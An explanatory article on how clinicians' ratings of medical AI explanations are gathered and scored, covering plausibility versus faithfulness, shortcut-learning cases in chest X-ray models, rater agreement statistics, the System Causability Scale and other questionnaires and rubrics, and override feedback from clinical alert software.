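# Clinicians' Ratings of AI Explanations: How They Are Collected and Whether They Predict Usefulness

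## What clinicians are asked to judge

Many medical AI systems show doctors an explanation of how they reached an output, and the people who build or buy these systems often ask doctors to rate it. For example, a clinician might look at an X-ray, the system's diagnosis and its explanation, then score how sensible or helpful the explanation was. If a hospital collects a few hundred such scores and they average 4.3 out of 5, that is direct evidence only that the doctors liked the explanations. Showing that the explanations accurately describe how the model works, or that they help doctors make fewer mistakes, would require separate evidence for each claim.

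An explanation, in this field, is anything a system shows to account for its output. Four kinds are common:

- A heatmap colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output, such as a patch of the lower right lung on an X-ray that the system has classified as pneumonia.
- Feature importance is a list or chart of the patient variables that supposedly mattered most. For a heart disease prediction, blood pressure and cholesterol might come at the top.
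- Similar cases are past patients who resemble the present one. Next to a suspicious breast lesion, a system might display four earlier mammograms with their biopsy results.
- A written rationale is an explanation in prose by a language model, for example a paragraph that goes from fever, a stiff neck and a spinal fluid result to a diagnosis of meningitis.

All four leave a gap between what is on the screen and what the reader takes it to mean. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) divides every explanation into evidence, the information extracted from the model, and interpretation, the meaning people attach to it. In a heatmap, the calculated colours are the evidence, and "The model diagnosed pneumonia because of this patch" is an interpretation, which can be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

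### Plausibility and faithfulness

The usual terms for this gap come from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration apply the same distinction to medical devices. They call faithfulness "fidelity", and treat a pneumonia heatmap as plausible if it marks the areas where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease.

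A doctor who scores that heatmap can see the image, the diagnosis and the coloured patches, and she knows from years of experience what pneumonia looks like, but she has no information about the inside of the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that plausibility checks reveal little about the model's mechanism because they compare an explanation with prior knowledge, which is independent of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should play no part in faithfulness testing, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

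Evidence about faithfulness has to come from intervening on the model or its input. Lago and colleagues describe several such tests. One is to delete the feature that the explanation ranks highest and check whether this changes the output more than deleting an unimportant feature does. Another is to scramble the model's learned parameters. If the heatmap looks the same afterwards, it cannot have depended much on what the model had learned.

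### A pneumonia model that relies on a marker

In an invented example, two hospitals pool their chest X-rays to train a pneumonia model. A third of the X-rays from Northside, a referral centre, show pneumonia, compared with one in a hundred from Southside. Every Northside image has a small letter N in the top corner to mark the hospital. The model learns to flag images with the N, because they are far more likely to show pneumonia, and learns very little about lungs.

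A patient at Northside has pneumonia in the lower right lung. The model outputs "pneumonia", which happens to be correct. One heatmap method explains this output by colouring the lower right lung, and another by colouring the letter N.

A radiologist would probably give the lung heatmap a high score, since it marks the spot she would have circled herself, and give the marker heatmap a very low one. But covering the lower right lung leaves the output at "pneumonia", so the lung heatmap is unfaithful despite being plausible. Covering the N changes the output to "no pneumonia", so the marker heatmap is faithful, however implausible it looks. Only the marker heatmap shows that the model relies on the N. This fault could lead to a wrong diagnosis for the next patient, who may have clear lungs and an N in the corner, or pneumonia and an X-ray from a clinic that prints no letter.

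The radiologist's low score can still help here if someone asks her why she gave it. If she answers that the colour is on the letter, the hospital is close to finding the problem. The score alone is not enough, because she could give a 1 out of 5 to a bad explanation of a sound model or a good explanation of a bad one. Lago and colleagues give a similar example, of a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the image background, and conclude that developers should evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently. But the procedure they recommend does not fit well with that conclusion, because it tests plausibility before fidelity and passes only explanation methods that do well on both to clinicians for study. At Northside, this could screen out the one method that exposed the fault.

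A problem similar to Northside's has occurred in real data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from US hospital systems, using 158,323 images in all. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and in about 1% of those from the other two systems. Because of this gap, ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and National Institutes of Health (NIH) images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They also trained a separate network to identify the hospital system. It was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

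Those heatmaps came from the network trained to identify hospitals, so they show only that a pneumonia model could have used the token as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues found better evidence that pneumonia models use the hospital to make predictions by varying how common pneumonia was at each training site while keeping the overall rate constant. With equal rates, the model did about as well on images from Indiana, which was not a training site, as on test images from the training sites (0.732 against 0.739). When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score on test images from the training sites rose to 0.899, while the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

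They also found that in NIH images, most of the 49 subregions they examined were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This is a problem for anyone who judges a heatmap by its location. A model could in principle pick up traces of the hospital's equipment from the lung area itself, and a heatmap over the lung would then be in the right place but still mislead the doctor about the model's reason. Chest drains raise a related concern. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes a result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a model for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) scored 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. A drain treats the condition and sits in the chest, so a heatmap that marked it might well seem plausible.

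*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) shows how an implausible heatmap can help researchers find a fault in a model. Heatmaps for COVID-19 models frequently marked the left/right labels at the edge of the X-ray, which raised the suspicion that the models relied on them. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the labels between positive and negative images. The models' predictions shifted with the labels, by more than they did after swaps of random patches of the same size.

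Strong attention to a marker in an image does not by itself prove that a model's diagnosis depends on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found one component of an image model that concentrated on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they switched off the corresponding component in a version trained for diagnosis, 5% of the predicted labels changed, and the changes were no more common in the affected images than in the rest. They take this to mean that other components carry the same information, but the result is at least as consistent with a classifier that makes little use of the text.

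### Trust, reliance and two kinds of usefulness

A hospital may reasonably care more about whether its doctors make better decisions than about what goes on inside the model, but a score does not settle either question. A questionnaire can measure trust, which is a clinician's stated willingness to depend on the system, and perceived usefulness, which is how helpful she says an explanation was. Reliance is how far her decision actually follows the AI's advice. Actual usefulness is how much the explanation improves her decisions, compared with the same advice without it.

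Good advice can help doctors even without an explanation, so doctors with an explained AI may outperform doctors with no AI even if the explanation added nothing. Lago and colleagues therefore suggest that clinicians perform the task with the same advice, both with and without the explanation. They would also count faster work as a benefit.

Reliance is easy to mistake for improvement, but the two can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, an AI system gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80.

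| What doctors see | Good advice followed (of 80) | Bad advice followed (of 20) | Total advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 70 | 8 | 78 | 82 |
| Advice with explanation A | 76 | 18 | 94 | 78 |
| Advice with explanation B | 74 | 4 | 78 | 90 |

With explanation A, doctors follow the AI's advice in 94 cases instead of 78. They accept six more good recommendations and ten more bad ones, so they get four more cases wrong. With explanation B, they still follow the advice in 78 cases but make eight more correct decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, the gain in correct decisions always equals the extra good advice followed minus the extra bad advice followed. A would score higher in a study that counted only how often doctors agreed with the AI.

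Explanations like A are a realistic worry for written rationales. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. They warn that this can feed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), attributes the problem to a mismatch between the user's goal of understanding the decision and the persuasive goal of an explanation designed to be plausible.

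For a rating to predict an outcome, explanations that score higher must also do better on that outcome, over enough cases to make luck an unlikely cause. The hospital's average of 4.3 does not show this by itself, because there is no lower-scoring explanation to compare with and no record of what the doctors decided. Even if ratings pick out the better of two explanation designs, they might not show which doctors benefit or which individual explanations are safe to act on.

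Even a rating that predicts good decisions does not establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its output is correct and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users do better with this system because nicer-looking highlights come with correct answers, and their ratings would presumably track accuracy as well. Yet the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached any answer. Highlights can also be faithful by the usual standard but useless to a reader. In the follow-up paper, Jacovi and Goldberg describe highlights that mark exactly the words a model received, where the model could recover the answer from the pattern of the marks and ignore the words.

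### The case for asking clinicians

It still makes sense to ask clinicians, because developers build these explanations for them, and an explanation that a radiologist cannot understand will not help her, however accurate it is. Lago and colleagues hold that only studies with medical professionals can assess usefulness. Doctors also catch errors that other people miss. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson even when a doctor would recognise flawed reasoning or invented content. A rationale that misstates a drug's effect is dangerous whether or not it faithfully describes the model, and clinicians are the right people to find that kind of error.

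There is also no standard faithfulness test that a hospital could use in place of its doctors' judgment. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent, formal definition of faithfulness. They thought perfect faithfulness was probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere, and they called for measures of how faithful an explanation is. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju reported in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) that there was still no universally agreed metric for the faithfulness of language-model explanations. They warned that unfaithful explanations could lead to wrong treatment if doctors accept them without checks.

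Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual faithfulness tests, which change the input and check how the output changes, work for language models at all. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and deleting a comma can change the answer. A model may also keep its answer after the relevant facts are removed from the prompt, because it draws on what it learned in training. Some of these problems seem to me to be reasons to run the tests many times with proper controls, more than reasons to abandon them. But they do mean that a single faithfulness score deserves about as much suspicion as a single average rating.

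Few researchers have evaluated explanations with both computed measures and a study of physicians. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) counted 102 papers that proposed or applied explanation methods for medical images. Of these, 35% evaluated the explanations with computed measures only, 8% with a study of physicians, and 5% with both.

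## Questionnaires and rubrics for rating explanations

An average rating of 4.3 out of 5 depends partly on the explanations and partly on which cases researchers show, which doctors they ask, what information they withhold and how they word the question. Two teams that make these choices differently could get quite different scores for the same heatmaps.

### Setting up a rating study

Suppose doctors give an average rating of 4.5 to explanations of correct outputs and 3.0 to explanations of wrong ones. If the model is correct in 80% of the cases shown, the overall average is 4.2. A developer who shows only correct outputs gets 4.5 from the same doctors for the same explanation method, and one who shows equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs gets 3.75. A random sample of patients comes closest to everyday use, but it may contain very few wrong outputs, which are the cases where an explanation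 could do the most good or harm. Researchers can add more wrong outputs to the sample as long as they report the scores for correct and wrong outputs separately.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) recommend that the researchers who built a system should not judge the quality of its explanations. Among clinicians, a senior radiologist may spot a misplaced heatmap at once, while a trainee is more likely to need the explanation and rely on it, so a score from one is weak evidence about the other.

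Blinding means hiding information that could sway the raters. Raters comparing two heatmap methods should not know which one their own hospital developed. If doctors wrote some rationales and a language model wrote others, researchers also have to hide the source of each, since a rater might score a text higher or lower because of who wrote it. Hiding the source completely is hard, because a long and evenly formatted rationale can reveal it. Careful researchers therefore ask the raters at the end to guess the source, and check whether they did better than chance.

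The order of cases affects ratings because a mediocre heatmap looks good after three bad ones, and because raters get tired. Showing the cases in a different random order to each rater spreads these effects evenly over the methods. Researchers must also decide whether the doctor makes her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. If she does, her rating may mostly reflect whether the AI agreed with her, but researchers will have a record of what she would have decided alone, which they need to measure reliance. If she sees the AI's diagnosis first, she may never form an independent opinion.

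Raters who are shown the correct diagnosis can check an explanation against it. A doctor who knows that the patient had a blood clot in the lung will see that a fluent argument for pneumonia reaches the wrong conclusion. This makes errors in rationales easier to find, but the ratings are a poor guide to how doctors would judge the same text on a ward, where nobody knows the diagnosis yet and the fluent argument might well get a 5.

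The wording of a questionnaire item also affects what it measures. Agreement with "This explanation is convincing" measures plausibility, "It helped me decide" measures perceived usefulness, and "I would depend on this system" measures trust. "This explanation shows how the model reached its answer" also measures plausibility, although it appears to be about faithfulness, because the doctor cannot see inside the model.

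### How closely raters agree

If only one doctor scores each explanation, researchers can't tell whether a low score reflects a bad explanation or a harsh rater. With two or more doctors, they can measure agreement. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which the raters gave the same answer, but this can be high by chance. For example, two radiologists who each accept nearly every heatmap will agree nearly all the time, even if neither is looking carefully.

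Kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that raters could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the invented example below, two radiologists rate 100 heatmaps as acceptable or unacceptable.

| | Mostly acceptable heatmaps | Evenly mixed heatmaps |
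|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 88 | 45 |
| Only radiologist A accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only radiologist B accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 2 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected by chance | 87% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |

In the mostly acceptable set, each radiologist accepts 93 of the 100 heatmaps. By chance they would both accept 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of the heatmaps and both reject 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, for a total of 87%. They agree on 90%, which is only 3 of the 13 percentage points possible above chance. At least one radiologist rejects 12 of the heatmaps, but both reject only two of those, so a hospital could not count on either radiologist to catch the heatmaps that the other thinks are bad. A low kappa does not prove that the raters were careless, though, because a few disagreements lower it sharply when nearly every item falls in one category. It is best to publish the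 counts along with kappa.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be large in practice. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites an audit of 21 language models used as automatic judges, in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. The audit tested models rather than doctors, but both measures are calculated the same way for doctors.

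For scores on a numerical scale, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. Suppose doctor A gives four explanations 2, 3, 4 and 5, and doctor B gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both rank the explanations in the same order, but B always scores one point lower. The variance between explanations is 1.67 and the variance between doctors is 0.5, so the ICC for absolute agreement is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77. Another version of the ICC ignores constant differences between raters and would be 1.0 here. That version is fine for choosing the best of four designs if both doctors score all of them, but it is misleading if A scores one design and B another, or if the hospital approves anything that scores above 3.

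Averaging over several raters makes the score more reliable. If the ICC for a single rater is 0.5 and raters' errors are independent, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of five has 0.83. But averaging does not remove errors that all the raters share. Ten radiologists at the invented Northside hospital might agree perfectly and still prefer the unfaithful explanation, all giving a 5 to the lung heatmap and a 1 to the heatmap over the letter N.

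### The System Causability Scale

Researchers often use a ready-made questionnaire. One of the best known in medicine is the System Causability Scale, which Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) introduced in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*. They define causability as the extent to which an explanation gives a user causal understanding effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily in a particular context of use. They modelled the scale on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire from 1986 for quickly judging whether a product is easy to use.

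A rater scores each of ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The final score is the sum divided by 50. As an illustration, a doctor at the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from age, sex, smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure. The statements below are paraphrased.

| Statement | Doctor's rating |
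|---|---|
| 1. The data covered all the relevant known causes in enough detail | 3 |
| 2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| 3. I could change how much detail I saw | 5 |
| 4. I needed no support to understand the explanations | 5 |
| 5. The explanations helped me understand causality | 5 |
| 6. I could use the explanations with what I already knew | 3 |
| 7. The explanations did not contradict one another | 5 |
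| 8. Most people would learn to understand them quickly | 3 |
| 9. I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
| 10. The explanations arrived promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, so the score is 43 / 50 = 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.20, because even strong disagreement earns a point, and a doctor who answered "neutral" throughout would score 0.60. This makes 0.86 easy to misread as 86%. The short labels for statements 4 and 9 in the paper's results table are also misleading, because they leave out the "not" and imply that the doctor did need support and references. If she had answered the labels as printed, those two ratings would have to be reversed, and the score would fall to 0.74.

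Agreement is the favourable answer to all ten statements, so a rater who tends to agree with any statement will raise the score. The older usability scale guards against this by alternating favourable and unfavourable statements. Holzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not equal the step from "neutral" to "agree", which makes sums and averages of these answers questionable.

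Statement 1 is about the data, and statements 3 and 10 are about the software around the explanation. The rest are mainly about comprehension and ease of use. Respondents don't have to judge whether the explanation accurately describes the model, or make a decision. Northside's lung heatmap could therefore score very well on this questionnaire. Holzinger and colleagues describe their contribution as measuring the user's perception of an explanation's utility, which is perceived usefulness.

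The original paper contains only this one worked example and announces an evaluation study. Later validation work has been modest. For an Italian translation, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, asked 15 experts whether each statement was necessary. They calculated a content validity ratio, which is 0 if half the experts say "necessary" and 1 if all of them do. They removed statement 8, which scored 0.08, so the Italian total is divided by 45. Statement 5, on causality, had the lowest ratio of those they kept (0.55), even though the scale is named for causability. They then tested the wording on five students, but did not establish whether the same person would give the same answers on another day.

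This kind of validation shows that experts think the questions belong in the questionnaire, but not that high-scoring explanations lead to better decisions, or even that different doctors give similar scores. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) makes the related criticism that the causability scale and the usability scale it was based on put brevity ahead of validity.

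Researchers have used the scale on clinical tools anyway. Alabi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, tried it on a website that predicts outcomes in tongue cancer. Attanasio and Mortezapour report that 11 pathologists rated the website, so each rater counts for about 9 percentage points. The explainability chart uses only statements 2 and 8, and statement 8 is the one the Italian experts later rejected. Another chart derives "fidelity" from items 7 and 3 of the usability scale, which cover how quickly people would learn the tool and how easy it is to use. The caption may name the wrong questionnaire, since items 7 and 3 of the causability scale, on contradictions and level of detail, fit the chart's labels better. Neither pair can measure fidelity in the sense of how faithfully an explanation reflects the model.

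### Satisfaction and trust

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it, which many studies treat as the same. Their goodness checklist is for independent researchers, who judge an explanation on its own for qualities such as clarity and precision. Their satisfaction scale is for users who have worked with the system, and measures how well they feel they understand it. A doctor who scores screenshots in an online survey is doing a task closer to the checklist, even if the survey takes its questions from the satisfaction scale.

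The draft satisfaction scale had nine statements. Users say whether:

- they understand from the explanation how the tool works
- the explanation is satisfying
- it has enough detail
- it contains irrelevant details
- it seems complete
- it tells them how to use the tool
- it is useful for their goals
- it says how accurate the tool is
- it lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to.

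The last two items could matter a great deal in a hospital, because a doctor who knows when a tool fails can ignore it then. But they record only whether she feels able to judge this, without testing whether she can.

Hoffman and colleagues tested the draft on 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers. Most were computer scientists, other researchers or students, and none was reported to be a clinician. They judged whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing because it is the only one where agreement is a negative rating, and the researchers recalculated their results without it. The average content validity ratio was 0.43 among participants with doctorates and 0.60 among computer scientists; the recommended minimum was 0.50. This test was more lenient than the Italian one because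 it counted votes for "useful" as well as "essential".

They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which is high. Alpha measures how much the answers to different questions rise and fall together. The figure seems to come from the same 35 people, who were judging the questions and had no explanation to rate. Even with real explanations, alpha could be high because people who like a system agree with every favourable statement about it.

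In a second test, eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00. The printed F statistic of 0.455 does not fit the printed p value of just under 0.08, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Either way, the result suggests that the scale can detect deliberately bad explanations. It does not show whether the scale can distinguish a true explanation from a false one when both are polished, which is a choice a hospital is more likely to face.

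Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues keep trust separate from satisfaction in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of this work. In 2018 they hypothesized that a satisfying explanation improves the user's mental model, meaning her understanding of how the system works, and that a better mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Because the goal is appropriate trust, more trust is not always better. If a doctor gives a trust score of 5 to a tool that is wrong in four cases out of ten, saying she can fully depend on it, she trusts it too much.

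### The FDA authors' framework

The framework by Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration is a scorecard rather than a questionnaire. It covers plausibility, fidelity, consistency (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) and usefulness (whether the explanation helps with the task). Clinical relevance, which means that an explanation addresses the particular question being considered, is part of usefulness and has no separate score. For example, if a doctor is assessing breast density, a clinically relevant heatmap should mark the dense tissue.

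Most of this scorecard does not need a clinician at the time of testing. Lago and colleagues used consistency, plausibility and fidelity to compare two heatmap methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion at a known position. They measured plausibility by how much the highlighted area overlapped with the lesion, whereas another study might have asked radiologists for a score. Ablation CAM did better on plausibility and fidelity. Changes in radiation dose and rotation noticeably altered the heatmaps even while the model's accuracy stayed stable, which a rating study that showed each image only once would not detect.

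Overlap is easy to calculate and repeatable, but it works best when the correct answer is a location on the image. Lago and colleagues point out that someone has to outline the lesion on real mammograms, and that radiologists also look at the surrounding tissue. They did not test usefulness or set pass marks, and they leave developers to justify thresholds for each application.

### Rubrics for written reasoning

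A written rationale has no area to measure, so evaluators use rubrics, which describe what earns each mark. Some rubrics come from medical education, such as IDEA, which grades how well trainees document their reasoning in patient notes. According to the review by Jiang and colleagues, raters using IDEA reached ICCs of only 0.53 to 0.64, depending on the part of the score. The revised version, R-IDEA, reached 0.84. These figures are for notes written by people, and the reliability of R-IDEA on language models' output remains unknown.

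Other rubrics were built for language models. In HealthBench, physicians write criteria for each conversation, and harmful content loses marks. MedR-Bench compares a model's written reasoning with reference reasoning from 1,453 published patient cases. Jiang and colleagues also describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which language models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those most important for safety. Simple totals can therefore mislead, because a rationale that meets most of the criteria may still leave out the instruction to send the patient to hospital.

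The review divides clinical reasoning into six dimensions, such as weighing possible diagnoses and handling uncertainty, and finds no instrument that covers all of them. Faithfulness is the clearest gap. The reviewers found one clinical study, based on multiple-choice questions, that tested it by intervening on a model's reasoning. They argue that better checklists cannot close the gap, because a checklist covers what a text says, and a text can be complete and correct without having influenced the answer. Medical educators usually accept a trainee's note as an account of her thinking, but there is much less reason to assume this of a language model's explanation. The review is a preprint with a single screener and no complete search log, so other faithfulness studies may well exist, though they would not affect the argument about checklists.

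The same three researchers have drafted a rubric of their own. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, score seven domains from 1 to 5:

1. Factual accuracy
2. Reasoning process
3. Diagnostic reasoning
4. Use of information over time
5. Uncertainty
6. Clinical safety
7. Communication

Each mark has a description. For factual accuracy, 1 means a false statement that could directly harm the patient, such as a wrong dose, and 3 means small errors of no clinical consequence. To earn a 5, an explanation must be accurate and must distinguish documented findings from inferences and general knowledge wherever confusing them would matter.

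A rationale for meningitis might be clear and well organised but mention a rash that appears nowhere in the patient's notes. Under this rubric it could get a 5 for coherence, which is part of the reasoning domain, but only a 2 for factual accuracy, because the rash is plausible but invented. On a single five-point question about quality, one doctor might give it a 4 for the argument and another a 2 for the rash, and nobody could tell from the scores that both had noticed the same strength and the same error. A separate flag marks errors that are critical for safety in the particular case, so that a high score for communication cannot hide them in an average.

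Jiang and colleagues describe their rubric as scoring "expressed" reasoning, and say that a score is not direct evidence of the model's internal process or of benefit to patients. Nobody has tested whether raters using the rubric agree, whether it measures what it should, or whether it is useful in practice. If a team changes the scoring rules after seeing some responses, Jiang and colleagues ask it to rescore all of those responses and test agreement on new ones. Otherwise, the team could adjust the rubric until raters agreed on the examples it already had.

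For automatic scoring, their review recommends splitting such descriptions into yes-or-no questions. It cites a study in which this raised the average agreement between 12 language-model judges by 0.45, though that figure is raw agreement. "Does the rationale mention a finding that is not in the notes?" depends less on taste than "How accurate is the rationale?", and doctors would probably agree on it more easily too.

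### What clinicians respond to

Clinicians bring their own idea of a good explanation to any questionnaire. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed the clinicians a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead when a patient's vital signs will set off a hospital's early warning system. For each of two patients, the screen listed the three factors that mattered most according to each of two explanation methods, and the two lists differed.

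Twelve of the 14 participants said that agreement with their own understanding of the patient was a reason to trust the tool. One doctor preferred a list because "it fits with my ground truth". Ten wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure, rather than routine facts like length of stay. Seven asked for explanations to be short and optional. Several said that explanations matter more for complicated patients, and two said that junior staff need them more. These are counts of participants who raised a subject in an open conversation, so others may have agreed without mentioning it.

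If these preferences carry over into ratings, a high score will often mean that the explanation matched what the clinician already thought. Ratings would then be a fair measure of plausibility, but they would put a faithful explanation of a strange model at a disadvantage, as with the letter N. Some clinicians may not rate this way, since four interview participants valued plausible explanations that could either reinforce or challenge their view.

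The participants were not much troubled that the two methods disagreed, and six said or implied that they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. That is sensible if the prediction is correct. Rahman and colleagues chose only cases in which it was, but clinicians on a real ward can't know this in advance. The study also judged the lists by whether they included the vital sign that set off the alarm. This is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the model might have predicted the alarm hours earlier from something else.

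The type of decision may also affect ratings. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a vignette study, in which clinicians decide on written or pictured cases instead of their own patients. They surveyed 420 US family and internal medicine physicians in 2023 and early 2024 about an imaginary tool called MedAssist. Some read about a woman with symptoms of depression who might need an antidepressant, and others about a woman with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who might need a referral. The researchers also varied how much they told the physicians about the tool and whether the tool recommended treatment.

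The type of decision did not significantly affect the main outcomes, physicians' confidence and whether they thought MedAssist had improved care. The differences in trust appeared only in exploratory analyses. Physicians in the prescribing group rated their trust in MedAssist to give consistent recommendations about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale (p = 0.027) and reported relying slightly more on their own examination. These analyses covered many questions with no stated correction for multiple testing, so a few results like these could appear by chance. The two groups also read about different conditions, so even a real difference might not be due to the greater risk of prescribing. Still, a hospital comparing explanations for a drug-dosing tool with those for a referral tool should not assume that equal scores mean equal quality.

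Telling physicians about MedAssist's origin, training data and performance made no significant difference after correction. Because this information described the tool in general, the result is weak evidence about explanations of individual outputs. Physicians who had used AI before, or knew it well, agreed more strongly, by 0.35 points, that MedAssist had improved the care they could provide, although the patient was fictional and no care was given. They did not report more trust in the tool.

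## Feedback collected inside working clinical software

Questionnaires and rubrics take clinicians away from their work to judge examples that a researcher has picked. Software in daily use can instead prompt doctors for feedback on their own patients' cases at the moment they decide, but most don't answer, and the question is usually much cruder.

How feedback is collected affects what the developer learns. A doctor who thinks an AI warning is wrong might click a thumbs-down button, pick a reason from a menu as she dismisses the warning, type a comment, or complain in a survey three months later. If she does none of these, a reviewer might still find the case in a random sample.

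| Route | What it records | Who usually sees it | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | One vote on a whole response | The team that monitors the tool | Prompts, alert thresholds, which tasks get a closer look |
| Reason code | One choice from a fixed menu | Auditors, and the alert team if it asks for a report | When the alert appears, and for which patients |
| Free-text comment | A few words about one patient | Often nobody, unless the hospital arranges it | The specific fault |
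| Periodic survey | General opinions of the tool | Managers and developers | Training, speed, screen design |
| Expert review of a sample | A grade for each output | The clinical quality team | Prompts, and whether to expand or stop the tool |

### Override comments and faulty alerts

The clearest example of feedback leading to repairs involves alerts much simpler than a language model. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) studied alerts at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Each alert follows a fixed rule, such as "if the patient takes this drug and has had no recent blood test, show a warning". Doctors who override an alert can type a reason. Hospitals keep these comments for audits, and the people who maintain the alerts typically don't see them, but a student happened to notice that some of the comments were furious.

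The researchers collected 36,369 comments on the 120 rules that had at least ten comments each. For each rule, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared the cases with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. She classed a rule as broken if at least one alert had fired contrary to that logic, and as improvable if the logic had overlooked something important in the chart. A second reviewer checked her conclusions. They found 62 broken rules and 13 improvable ones, together more than a quarter of the 282 rules active in the period. Because one misfire was enough to class a rule as broken, many of these rules may have worked correctly most of the time. But the reviewers didn't investigate rules with fewer than ten comments, and some of those were probably faulty too.

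One alert warned that a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had a potassium level below 3.0 or no measurement in the last 90 days. A doctor replied, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3". The alert was firing whenever the potassium field contained text instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" (meaning the blood sample was damaged). After the maintenance team corrected the rule, weekly firings fell from 977 to 474. Another alert called for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops and didn't need the tests.

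How often a rule's alerts drew comments was a poor guide to whether the rule was faulty. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules this way, only 8 of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 or so expected from a random order. Ranking by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A classifier trained on hand-labelled comments found 17, which hardly justified the extra work. The hospital group now emails every comment from the past day to the maintenance team, with the angry ones highlighted.

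These alerts also included a kind of explanation, because the on-screen text gave the reason for the warning. In the digoxin case, that reason was false for some of the patients who triggered the alert, and doctors could see this because it was a claim about the chart. Reviewers could then read the rule to find out what had actually triggered the alert. This tested whether the explanation was faithful, and it was easy to do because the rule's logic was short and readable, unlike the internals of a language model.

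Reason codes carry less information than comments. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Users selected no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, the reason was "physician approved override", which gives a developer almost no useful information. Users typed a comment for fewer than one in 200 overrides, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC".

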